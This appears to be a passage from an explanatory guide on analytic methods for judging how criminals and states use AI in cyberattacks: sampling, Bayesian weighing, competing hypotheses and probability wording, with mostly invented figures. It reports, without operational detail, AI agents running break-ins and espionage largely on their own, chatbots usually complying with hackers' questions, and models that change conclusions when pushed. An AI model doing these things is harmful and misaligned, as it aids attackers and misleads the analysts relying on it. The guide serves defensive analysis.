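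To estimate adoption, researchers would need a random sample and a rule that separates talking about AI from using it. As an invented example, suppose they sample 2,000 active members of several forums and find that 300 have discussed AI, 60 describe using it in a crime, and 10 describe having an AI agent carry out an attack. They could then report adoption as 15%, 3% or 0.5%, but only the last figure is about attacks carried out by AI agents.

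Even a good sample of forum posts would miss people who read without posting, use private channels or work for a state. Some members boast, and others keep quiet about methods that work. If researchers repeated the study in the same forums with the same rules, these biases might stay similar enough for the trend to be useful.

### Forecasts and risk models

Expert forecasts turn existing knowledge into predictions that people can check later, though they add no new observations. In a companion study to the biology trial, subject-matter experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

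The second forecast implied about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but only four succeeded. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks would be for novices. It's less clear that they were wrong about uplift. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's range of 0.24 to 2.62.

An average forecast also hides disagreement. The average would be 27% whether everyone had predicted 27% or half had predicted 7% and half 47%. In the second case the forecasters would hold two incompatible views, and an analyst should find out why before using the average. Asking each forecaster for a range and reasons would show which case applies.

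Lukošiūtė and Swanda use a qualitative risk model that separates how often criminals will use an AI capability from the impact of that use. To judge frequency, they ask whether the capability cuts costs, allows larger operations, is easy to use and helps to avoid defences. To judge impact, they ask who would adopt it, whether it makes new attacks possible and whether it brings in new attackers. They applied the model to chatbots that answer hackers' technical questions. In a test with 100 prompts, the chatbots usually complied but were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk to be moderate because the practical advantage to attackers was limited.

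A quantitative model multiplies numbers instead. In this invented example, each input has a 95% range from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

| Input | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Active criminals | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Attempts by each in a year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 2.5% to 10% |
| Loss from each success | $100,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 |

The central estimate is $5 million a year. If the errors in the four inputs are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 95% range for the total is about $1.25 million to $20 million, a 16-fold spread. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because one expert who tends to exaggerate supplied every number, the range is about $0.3 million to $80 million, a 256-fold spread. Reporting only the $5 million would omit this uncertainty.

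The modeller accounts for uplift from AI by changing the inputs. If AI raised attempts from 10 to 15 and the success rate from 5% to 7%, expected losses would rise to $10.5 million. Decoys could help to estimate the number of attempts, and uplift trials could help with the success rate. But if an input were as uncertain as the main result of the biology trial, the model couldn't show whether AI made losses rise or fall.

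### Combining evidence that seems to conflict

Suppose an analyst is judging how criminals use AI agents to carry out break-ins. Tests by the UK institute show that this is possible. The invented forum study suggests that few criminals do it, since only 10 of 2,000 members describe doing so. AI companies report that this use is growing.

These findings can all be true, because whether the practice exists, how common it is and whether it is increasing are separate questions. If the share of criminals who do this rose from 0.2% to 0.5% in a year, for example, it would have more than doubled but would still be small. The next table gives an invented likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence on each question. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence doesn't help answer the question.

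| Question | Starting estimate | Capability test | Forum study | Company report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has any criminal done this? | 70% | 1.2 | 2 | 20 | 99% |
| Do more than 5% of active criminals do it? | 30% | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10% |
| Has the number at least doubled in a year? | 50% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 64% |

The company report settles whether criminals use agents at all, because the company can watch an agent at work. Its ratio for frequency is 1, because a company that publishes striking cases would have some to publish whether 1% or 10% of criminals used agents. The forum study is the only evidence on frequency here. Its ratio is 0.25 rather than far lower because members who use agents may not say so. Its ratio for the trend is 1 because the researchers did the study only once.

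On the trend, the company report gets only 1.5 because better detection could produce the same rise. The report's categories can weaken this evidence further. Anthropic notes that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which it used to sort the activity of its banned accounts, has no category yet for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. Counts of the catalogue's techniques therefore can't directly show whether such attacks became more common. The capability test gets slightly more than 1 because better models give criminals a new opportunity, but they may not take it.

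Circular reporting can inflate these results, so the analyst should use each observation only once per question. If the analyst in the example also counted a think-tank summary of the company's report as separate evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, the chance of a doubling would rise from 64% to 73% without any new information. Similarly, Palisade's study, dashboard and essay and the chapter by Mittelsteadt and colleagues should count only once, because they all describe one set of decoys. The Taiwanese news report *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) and Faisal's article both report Amazon's own data, so they are not separate measurements, even though 林 gives the first-quarter figure as 689,000 and Faisal gives 680,000.

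To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an analyst can write down next to each claim who first observed it, when and how, and then give claims with the same observer and the same data one shared ratio. The analyst should also check whether the starting estimate already includes some of the evidence. If it was set at 50% because AI models had improved so much, it already reflects the capability test. The test should then get a ratio of 1, which would lower the result from 64% to 60%.

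Different observers can still miss the same actors. A state group that runs its own model, stays off criminal forums and chooses its targets carefully would probably escape detection by AI companies, forum researchers and decoys. The low adoption figure in the example therefore applies to ordinary criminals, and the analyst would need other evidence to extend it to such a group.

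## Comparing rival explanations, and whether structured techniques help

Public reports describe few AI-run operations, meaning ones in which AI carries out most of the steps itself, by the most capable states. Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 to a Chinese state group, and in 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft reported that a Russian group had used AI for much of its work. There are four main explanations for why such cases are rare in the public record:

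- Few operations: these states seldom let AI run an operation.
- Unmonitored systems: they often do, but with models that no AI company watches.
- Non-disclosure: companies or governments detect many of these operations but don't publish them.
- Unrecognised AI: investigators find the operations but miss AI's part in them.

Each of these explanations probably accounts for some of the gap, and the analyst has to judge which accounts for most of it. An analyst could easily settle on the first one that seems to fit. Structured analytic techniques are written procedures meant to prevent that by exposing assumptions and testing alternatives. They became a standard part of intelligence training after agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

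### Checking the key assumptions

In a key assumptions check, the analyst starts from a conclusion and works back to what it depends on. *RT Handbook v6*, a US Army guide for staff who challenge their colleagues' plans, divides this into four steps. The analyst writes down the current conclusion, lists every premise behind it (including unstated ones), asks why each must be true, and keeps only those the conclusion can't do without. This takes an hour or two and is most useful at the start of a project.

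Suppose the current conclusion is that capable states seldom let AI run their operations, because otherwise we would have heard of more cases. That conclusion relies on several premises.

| Premise | Why it might be false |
|---|---|
| These states use models that a company monitors | OpenAI found that a Chinese influence effort also used locally run models |
| Companies publish the state cases they detect | Police requests, contracts and the wish to protect detection methods can all keep a case private |
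| Investigators recognise AI's part in a break-in | The attacker's prompts are seldom on the victim's network |
| "AI-run" means the same thing in every report | Anthropic's own wording about the AI's share of the work varied |

If one of the first three premises is false, one of the other explanations becomes more likely, so the check also helps find alternatives.

One of the handbook's questions is whether an assumption was once true but is now less so. The premise about monitored models gets weaker as open-weight models improve, because a state then gives up less capability by running its own model.

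The last step shortens the list. The premise about investigators matters mainly for operations that AI companies can't see or don't publish, because if a company sees an operation and publishes it, nobody at the victim's end has to recognise anything. The analyst can settle the meaning of "AI-run" in advance by writing a definition.

The opposite conclusion, that these states run many hidden AI operations, assumes that they gain enough from AI to change how they work. They might not, since they already have trained staff and working tools. Google's analysts also noted that current AI attack tools give up stealth for speed, which makes them poorly suited to a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year.

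### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a technique for comparing several explanations against the same evidence. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual for junior and mid-level analysts, describes it in ten steps. After defining the problem, the analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses and the relevant evidence, then puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The analyst rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, removes items that don't help distinguish the hypotheses, and draws a tentative conclusion. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, reports it, and names future events that would suggest it was wrong.

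The hypotheses should be mutually exclusive, so each column here means "this is the main reason". The ratings are illustrative and run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Few operations | Unmonitored systems | Non-disclosure | Unrecognised AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company found a state-linked group on a monitored model | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Victims' reports rarely mention AI (assumed for this example) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
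| Staff of a state-linked influence effort ran models locally | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies prefer to publish striking cases | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Inconsistency score | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The table leaves out the British tests in which AI models completed a simulated break-in. Those results fit all four explanations equally well, so they can't help to choose between them.

ACH adds up only the negative ratings and ranks first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Here, that is the hypothesis that AI was used but not recognised. But it is hard to think of a report that would count against this hypothesis, because an investigator who overlooks AI writes much the same report as one who had no AI to find. An explanation can therefore rank well in ACH either because it is right or because it is hard to contradict.

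The result could also easily change. If the analyst decides that the state-linked group was careless and that its colleagues do use private models, the −1 for unmonitored systems becomes 0 and two explanations tie for first. The Army manual warns that ACH may give a wrong answer when there is too little evidence or when most of it comes from a single source. Both problems are serious here because a few AI companies supply so much of what we know.

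*RT Handbook v6* includes Heuer's question about what expected evidence is missing, a step that the Army manual's list lacks. For example, if companies were holding back many state cases, we might expect some to surface later in court or through former employees. If none did, that would count against non-disclosure, though only a little if the cases are recent.

### Why counting only inconsistencies misleads

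*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of what is wrong with this scoring. Five items of evidence get ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. Only the negative ratings count, so the four items that strongly support A have no effect. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks as more likely.

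To see how much information this discards, suppose that each point on the scale stands for a doubling of the odds (an invented conversion) and that the five items are independent. A's ratings add up to 6 and B's to 0, so the evidence would favour A by 2^6, or 64 to 1, but ACH would still rank B above A.

Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence questions rarely involve claims of this kind. One confirmed case refutes the claim that no state has ever used a commercial model for espionage, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that few do.

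The rule has a sensible purpose, because people tend to collect evidence that fits their favourite explanation without noticing that it fits the others equally well. Comparing ratings along each row deals with that problem without ignoring supporting evidence. *RT Handbook v6* tells analysts to tally both consistent and inconsistent evidence, so not every version of ACH has this flaw. In the table above, counting both would leave unrecognised AI in first place but put non-disclosure last.

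ACH has other weaknesses even when analysts count supporting evidence. It doesn't include base rates, and its manuals don't define "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Analysts also get no guidance on overlapping evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was made more obvious. An analyst of AI misuse would make the same mistake by giving separate rows to a company's report and a news article based on it.

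### Checking for deception

A state that hides its use of AI is practising denial, and one that plants false clues is practising deception. *RT Handbook v6* has four sets of questions for spotting deception, each with an acronym:

- MOM: does the actor have the motive, opportunity and means to deceive?
- POP: would deception fit the opposition's past practices?
- MOSES: could someone manipulate our sources?
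- EVE: what does an evaluation of the evidence show?

For the most capable states, the answer to the first two is almost always yes. They gain if rivals underestimate them, they can run private models or imitate another country's hackers, and the Soviet Union hid an entire biological weapons programme. These answers would be the same whether or not a state was hiding AI operations now, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An analyst who stopped there would find possible deception in almost every case involving these states.

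The question about sources is more useful for separating strong evidence from weak. An AI company has records of whether its model ran commands, so it would be hard to fool about that, but much easier to fool about who was giving the instructions. The analyst should therefore trust a company more on what the AI did than on which state was behind it.

Evaluating the evidence means looking for a source that the same deception wouldn't affect. In the Russian case, a false identity on Claude would not by itself have produced the malware that Microsoft analysed, though the group could still have misled both Anthropic and Microsoft about which Russian agency it served.

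In its handbook, the Defense Intelligence Agency argues that analysts too often leave denial and deception to a separate review, when they should consider them while checking each source, its information and its relevance. This approach suits AI misuse well because the risk of deception varies widely between claims in the same threat report. The agency also warns that once analysts accept that deception is possible, they may doubt all their evidence and reach no conclusion. A short list of questions limits that doubt to particular claims.

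### Putting probabilities on the explanations

Bayes' rule counts evidence for an explanation as well as evidence against it, and it requires the analyst to state a starting estimate. This example uses the first two items from the ACH table. All the numbers are invented, and the middle columns give the probability of each observation if that explanation is the main one.

| Explanation | Starting estimate | State-linked operator found on a monitored model | Victims' reports rarely mention AI | Result |
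|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few operations | 40% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Unmonitored systems | 25% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Non-disclosure | 20% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Unrecognised AI | 15% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% |

For the "few operations" explanation, the analyst multiplies 0.40 × 0.3 × 0.8 and gets 0.096. The four products add up to 0.2685, and 0.096 is 36% of that. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the two observations are independent under any one explanation.

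The evidence does little to distinguish between the explanations. No estimate moves by more than about 10 points, and the combined probability of the three explanations in which states run many AI operations rises only from 60% to 64%. "Few operations" remains the most likely explanation because it had the highest starting estimate. If all four had started at 25%, "unrecognised AI" would now be the most likely at 38%, and "few operations" would be at 21%. Two analysts who agree about every piece of evidence could therefore still disagree about which explanation is most likely, and should then discuss their starting estimates.

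To settle this, the analyst needs a different kind of evidence, an observation that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Suppose an outside auditor read a large AI company's unpublished case files. If the chance of finding several AI-run state operations there is 80% under non-disclosure, 10% under unrecognised AI and 5% under each of the other two explanations, finding them would raise the probability of non-disclosure from 22% to 78%. Not finding them would lower it to about 6%. Either result would change the estimates far more than another published case would.

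A different search would test whether few operations exist. Specialists could re-examine a random sample of past state break-ins for signs of AI-driven work. If many showed such signs, it would be much less likely that few operations exist, and AI companies could then check whether the same break-ins appeared in their own records. Break-ins with clear signs of AI but no trace at any company would suggest that the attackers used unmonitored systems. Finding no signs would be evidence that few operations exist only if the specialists could reliably recognise AI's work, which they could test by mixing simulated AI attacks into the sample.

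### What happened when researchers tested ACH

*RT Handbook v6* and the Army manual both call ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data. Mandel and colleagues found the same claim in a 2009 US government primer, which cited no evidence for it.

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to be trained in ACH and use it, while the other half worked as they liked. Each analyst read about a fictional region with four tribes and estimated the chance that a certain person belonged to each tribe. The analysts knew how large the tribes were and how common 12 characteristics were in each. If the characteristics were treated as independent, Bayes' rule gave a correct answer to compare with the analysts' estimates.

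Analysts' probabilities differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. The difference could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, ACH may have reduced the average gap by up to 0.02 or increased it by up to 0.11, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. ACH also didn't help analysts rank the tribes in the right order.

Neither group did well. Random guesses would have had an average error of 0.33. Someone who ignored all 12 characteristics and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of about 0.095, less than half that of the average analyst. On this task, using base rates mattered more than the choice of technique.

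ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group (1 would be a perfect match). However, the ACH users who judged usefulness best were no more accurate than the rest. They seem to have identified the useful evidence but combined it poorly.

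The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. When the same analysts judged only whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their answers added up to roughly 100%. People tend to give a possibility a higher total probability when it is split into parts. The list of four explanations could have this effect, because it splits "many operations, but we don't hear of them" into three. An analyst should estimate the chance of that whole group before looking at the parts, then make the parts add up to it.

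*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the written work from the same experiment. The analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. Evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent. Four in five of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table without being told to, so the experiment compared ACH with fairly orderly work rather than pure intuition. The two papers describe the same 50 people, so they count as one test.

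Critics could object that real analysts rarely get exact percentages from perfectly reliable sources. Karvetski and Mandel responded with a task that used vague evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and randomly assigned them to use ACH software or no particular technique. In six cases about a suspect, participants read statements with words such as "likely", along with codes for the informant's reliability and the information's credibility. Participants first translated the words and codes into numbers, so that Karvetski and Mandel could check whether each participant's later judgements followed from their own reading of the evidence.

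People who used ACH were no more consistent than those who didn't on any of several tests. Both groups gave different answers to cases with the same structure and changed their minds too little in response to evidence. ACH users also treated some evidence as favouring one side when it favoured neither. The participants weren't professional analysts, and the task had no correct answer, so it couldn't measure accuracy directly.

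Two experiments published in 2024 examined the ACH table and the bias it is meant to cure. In the first, 161 university students and staff saw the same evidence in an ACH-style table, in a table with the hypotheses down the side, or as text. Those who saw the hypotheses down the side were least likely to rely only on supporting evidence, and the ACH layout had no such benefit. In the second, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets saw ACH-style tables. About two-thirds weighed evidence for and against, 19% relied only on support, and 15% relied only on contradiction, as ACH requires. Only a third of that last group changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides. The exact figure means little because the group had just nine people, but the experiment gave no sign that most analysts need a rule against using supporting evidence.

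Mandel co-wrote three of these papers, and a few researchers who often work together have done most of the recent testing. Their results would be more convincing if an unconnected team replicated them.

### What defenders of the techniques reply

Artner, Girven and Bruce set out the case for techniques like ACH in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The techniques make an analyst's reasoning visible, help colleagues see where they disagree, and address known errors in thinking. A test of accuracy would not necessarily detect any of these benefits.

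A table is useful for judging AI misuse, where all the evidence is public, because it shows readers each rating. A reader who disagrees with the −1 for non-disclosure can say so and work out how changing it would affect the result. An analyst who turns out to be wrong can also find the rating responsible. But a table doesn't guarantee clear reasoning. In a small sample of US intelligence papers, Artner and colleagues found that those using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though authors may have chosen the techniques for topics that already called for one. The papers also didn't always make the logic behind the techniques clear.

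The objection that the tasks were unrealistic is still partly valid. *RT Handbook v6* and the Army manual recommend ACH for small teams whose members challenge one another, but the experiments with 50 analysts and 227 graduates tested people working alone. Participants also didn't have to find the evidence or think up the hypotheses, the steps in which a list of alternatives might help most. Newly trained analysts may also do worse than those who have used the technique for years.

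Earlier tests had mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments that a US military intelligence college published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional intelligence background. Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques took too long.

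The parts that don't depend on the score are worth keeping. In the example, the assumptions check turned up three rival explanations, and the table made it easy to see which evidence didn't distinguish between them. Probabilities are better than a count of minus signs for the final weighing, and a little training in using them may help. Karvetski and Mandel mention a study by Mandel in which 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the option they had rated as more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did.

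### Making judgements coherent and pooling them

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. First they made each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers took 5 points off each. This step cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the ACH group and the others.

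Then they averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts. The error fell to 0.09, 61% below where it started. Most of the gain from averaging came with groups of only two or three, so a small team could get much of the benefit.

Here is how three analysts might do this for the AI puzzle, with invented estimates.

| | Few operations | Unmonitored systems | Non-disclosure | Unrecognised AI | Total |
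|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 160% |
| Adjusted | 35% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| Analyst 2 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 120% |
| Adjusted | 55% | 15% | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Analyst 3 | 25% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 140% |
| Adjusted | 15% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 100% |
| Average of the adjusted rows | 35% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 100% |

The analysts should write down their estimates before they talk, or the first to speak may sway the others. They should also discuss why analyst 3 gives non-disclosure 40% and analyst 2 gives it 5%. If analyst 3 has worked at an AI company and seen cases go unpublished, the others should change their estimates to reflect that rather than just average theirs with analyst 3's.

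Much of the 61% improvement came from averaging out overconfident, extreme answers. When Mandel and colleagues averaged random answers, the error fell by a similar amount. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 0.135, already better than the typical analyst's adjusted answer. The analysts did have some knowledge to pool, because their averaged answers had a lower error than that, and larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers didn't achieve.

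Pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all three analysts in the example rely on the same Anthropic report and it overstates the AI's role, their average will overstate it too.

### Using language models as analysts

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do parts of this work. It gave 15 models the facts of 988 cases from science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation, without the experts' conclusions, and asked them to propose explanations worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs. Explanations from three of the models ranked above those taken from the experts' own documents, which suggests that a language model could help an analyst avoid overlooking an explanation.

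Zhong and colleagues also let the models use structured analytic techniques. The effects varied by model, which resembles the mixed results with people. The rankings measure how well grounded, distinct and useful a judge found the explanations, not whether they were true. None of the subject areas was intelligence analysis.

A model may be less reliable at weighing the explanations once it has them. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with a known correct answer. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular answer. If an analyst asks a model to confirm that states are hiding their AI operations, it may therefore agree even if the evidence is weak. It would be safer to ask neutrally, then ask again with a push in each direction, and give the answer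 little weight if it follows the push.

Software can also keep the comparison organised. With *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing judgements and a language model helps to evaluate both against a collection of documents. Its developers assessed it through example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether people find the tool useful but not whether it makes their judgements more accurate. A trial could test accuracy by randomly assigning analysts to work with or without the tool on past cases that have known outcomes but are new to both the analysts and the model.

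## Writing the judgement and checking it later

After comparing the explanations, an analyst still has to tell readers how likely the conclusion is and how well the evidence supports it. "AI attacks on banks could increase" includes neither, and it would be true whether the chance was 2% or 98%. US and UK intelligence agencies use fixed vocabularies to avoid sentences like this.

### Words that stand for percentages

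ODNI's ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of terms for seven bands of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, which developed from a yardstick that Defence Intelligence created in the early 2000s.

| US range | US terms | Closest UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
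| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

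Adjacent US bands share an endpoint, so an analyst could call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The UK bands have gaps between them, but an analyst who rounds to the nearest 5% will find a term for every probability except exactly 50%. The same word can also cover different probabilities in the two countries. "Unlikely" includes a 40% chance on the US scale, but the UK scale calls that a "realistic possibility".

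The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might look too precise. Rounding the number or giving a range would also avoid that problem, and would give the reader more information than a word does. "Unlikely" in the US scale covers 20% to 45%, so for a bank facing a possible loss of $10 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2 million to $4.5 million.

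### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen. Confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and an analyst who knows almost nothing about a new hacking group might also give a 50% chance that it uses AI. One leaked chat could raise the analyst's estimate to 95%, but no record of past tosses would change the estimate for the fair coin.

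ODNI lets analysts base their confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

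ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who skims "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". Two sentences are safer: "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because two independent sources support it."

Likelihood and confidence are still connected. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in June 2024, gives the example of analysts who judge that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade" Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence. The paper calls the pairing nonsensical, and arithmetic shows why. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the analyst might hold after learning more. If it is 97% today, there can be at most a 6% chance that new evidence will lower it to 50% or less. An analyst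 who thinks such a drop is more likely than that should have given a probability below 97%.

### The trouble with confidence levels

The same paper argues that US agencies have never settled what confidence levels mean. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All stressed source quality, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many of these factors also affect the probability, so readers couldn't tell what the confidence level added.

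Senior officials complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to separate the two kinds of statement. ODNI wrote the rule into the 2015 directive, but the confusion continued. Analysts also seemed to default to "moderate" for most products, and a label that hardly varies gives readers little information. The paper's information ends in April 2019, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

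The paper describes four options. Agencies could reinforce the current system by agreeing on clear definitions and testing them before adoption. They could also refine it by rebuilding the concept, replace it with another way to express uncertainty, or do nothing. The paper asks readers to vote on these options instead of choosing one itself. It does suggest that the concept may be at fault, in which case better guidance wouldn't be enough.

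An older experiment suggests that readers value probabilities more than confidence ratings. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency added percentages for probability, and the letters A, B and C for confidence in the source material, to some of its products in January 1976. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters, which the agency dropped that July. Those who replied may have been keener than the rest, and their approval doesn't show that the percentages were accurate.

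An outside analyst and their readers have no agreed definition of "moderate confidence", so it is better to leave the label out. The analyst can instead give a probability or a range, then explain what the estimate is based on and what would change it.

### A vague statement rewritten

The statement "AI-enabled attacks pose a growing and potentially serious threat to the financial sector" is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't help anyone set a budget. The assessment below replaces it with claims that could turn out to be wrong. The events in it are real, but all the probabilities and rates are invented.

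> This illustrative assessment is dated 5 December 2026. In 2027, an AI agent will likely (about 70%) carry out most of the steps in at least one break-in in which a financial firm with 1,000 or more employees loses data. There is about a 38% chance that such a case will become public by 30 June 2028, with AI's role confirmed. These figures assume 100 data breaches a year at such firms, with AI agents running 1.2% of them, and a 40% chance that each AI-run case becomes public. Google has seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human involved, and the FBI has warned that attackers used an open-source AI tool against financial organisations. These reports are good evidence that the methods are in use, but neither counts AI-run breaches at large firms. The judgement depends most on the 1.2% share. At 0.5%, the chance of at least one case is about 40%,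 and at 2.5% it is about 90%. The strongest alternative is that AI agents are too noisy to get past a large firm's defences, so people will still run every successful break-in there. Google's analysts noted that current AI attack tools give up stealth for speed. We don't know how many breaches large firms suffer, what AI companies have found but not published, or how often investigators recognise an AI agent's work. Three events would help test the judgement. The first is an incident-response firm publishing, by 31 March 2027, the AI-run share of all the break-ins it investigated. None in 500 would suggest a share of at most 0.6%, and so a chance of at most about 45%. The second is testers reporting, by 30 June 2027, whether AI agents can break into a simulated network as well defended as a large bank's. Repeated failures would support the alternative. The third is a large financial firm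 or its investigators confirming, by 31 December 2027, an AI-run breach from that year, which would settle the main judgement.

The 70% comes from the Poisson distribution. If each of 100 breaches has a 1.2% chance of being AI-run, the expected number of AI-run cases is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.2), or 70%. Multiplying 1.2 by the 40% chance of publication gives 0.48 expected public cases, and the same formula then gives a 38% chance of at least one.

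The 1.2% is the linchpin assumption, meaning that the argument depends on it. ODNI expects analysts to state such assumptions, while PHIA, the British office behind the yardstick, writes only that they "may". An outsider has good reason to follow ODNI's stricter rule, because readers can then put in their own figure and see how the result changes.

Because the indicators have dates, the analyst learns something even when nothing is published. If no firm has published a count by the end of March, the analyst knows that this evidence is still missing and can't keep expecting it indefinitely.

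### Revising the judgement

Suppose that on 20 April 2027 an AI company reports three AI-run break-ins at large financial firms. All three happened in the second half of 2026, and the company found them by running a new detector over old records.

The original assumptions implied only 0.6 such break-ins in six months, so the 1.2% share now looks too low. Three cases are too few to estimate a new rate precisely, but the analyst might raise the share to 2%. That gives two expected cases in 2027 and an 86% chance of at least one. The new detector should make future cases more likely to become public. If the chance of publication rises from 40% to 50%, the chance of at least one public case becomes 63%.

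ODNI's seventh tradecraft standard asks analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, and whether new information or different reasoning changed it. A short note is enough:

> Revision, 20 April 2027: We have raised the main estimate from 70% to 86%, and the chance of a public case from 38% to 63%. The three new cases happened before our December assessment, in which we probably underestimated how often AI agents were breaking into large firms. They don't show that such attacks have increased since then. We raised the chance of a public case partly because the company can now find cases it used to miss.

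Only the analyst's view of the world changed between December and April, but a reader who saw just the two percentages would probably think the danger had grown. If the company had run the same detector over the first half of 2026 and found one case, the comparison would be fairer but still weak, because if each of four cases were equally likely to fall in either half-year, at least three would fall in the second half 31% of the time.

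### An official assessment

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in May 2025, is a useful comparison. It attaches yardstick terms to most of its judgements. It also states an important assumption when it says there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if cyber defences lag or don't change.

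The published assessment has no confidence ratings and lists no indicators. It draws partly on classified intelligence, which would explain why it doesn't list its sources, but indicators could have been public events. Some of its predictions are also hard to check. For example, it predicts that AI will increase the "frequency and intensity of cyber threats" but gives no way to measure either.

Its most interesting prediction was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", which means a chance of about 25–35%. In 2026 investigators reported attacks that ran without human involvement. The NCSC didn't define "advanced", so it is unclear whether these attacks qualify. Even if they do, the prediction wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The next sentence is harder to defend, because the NCSC wrote without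 any qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

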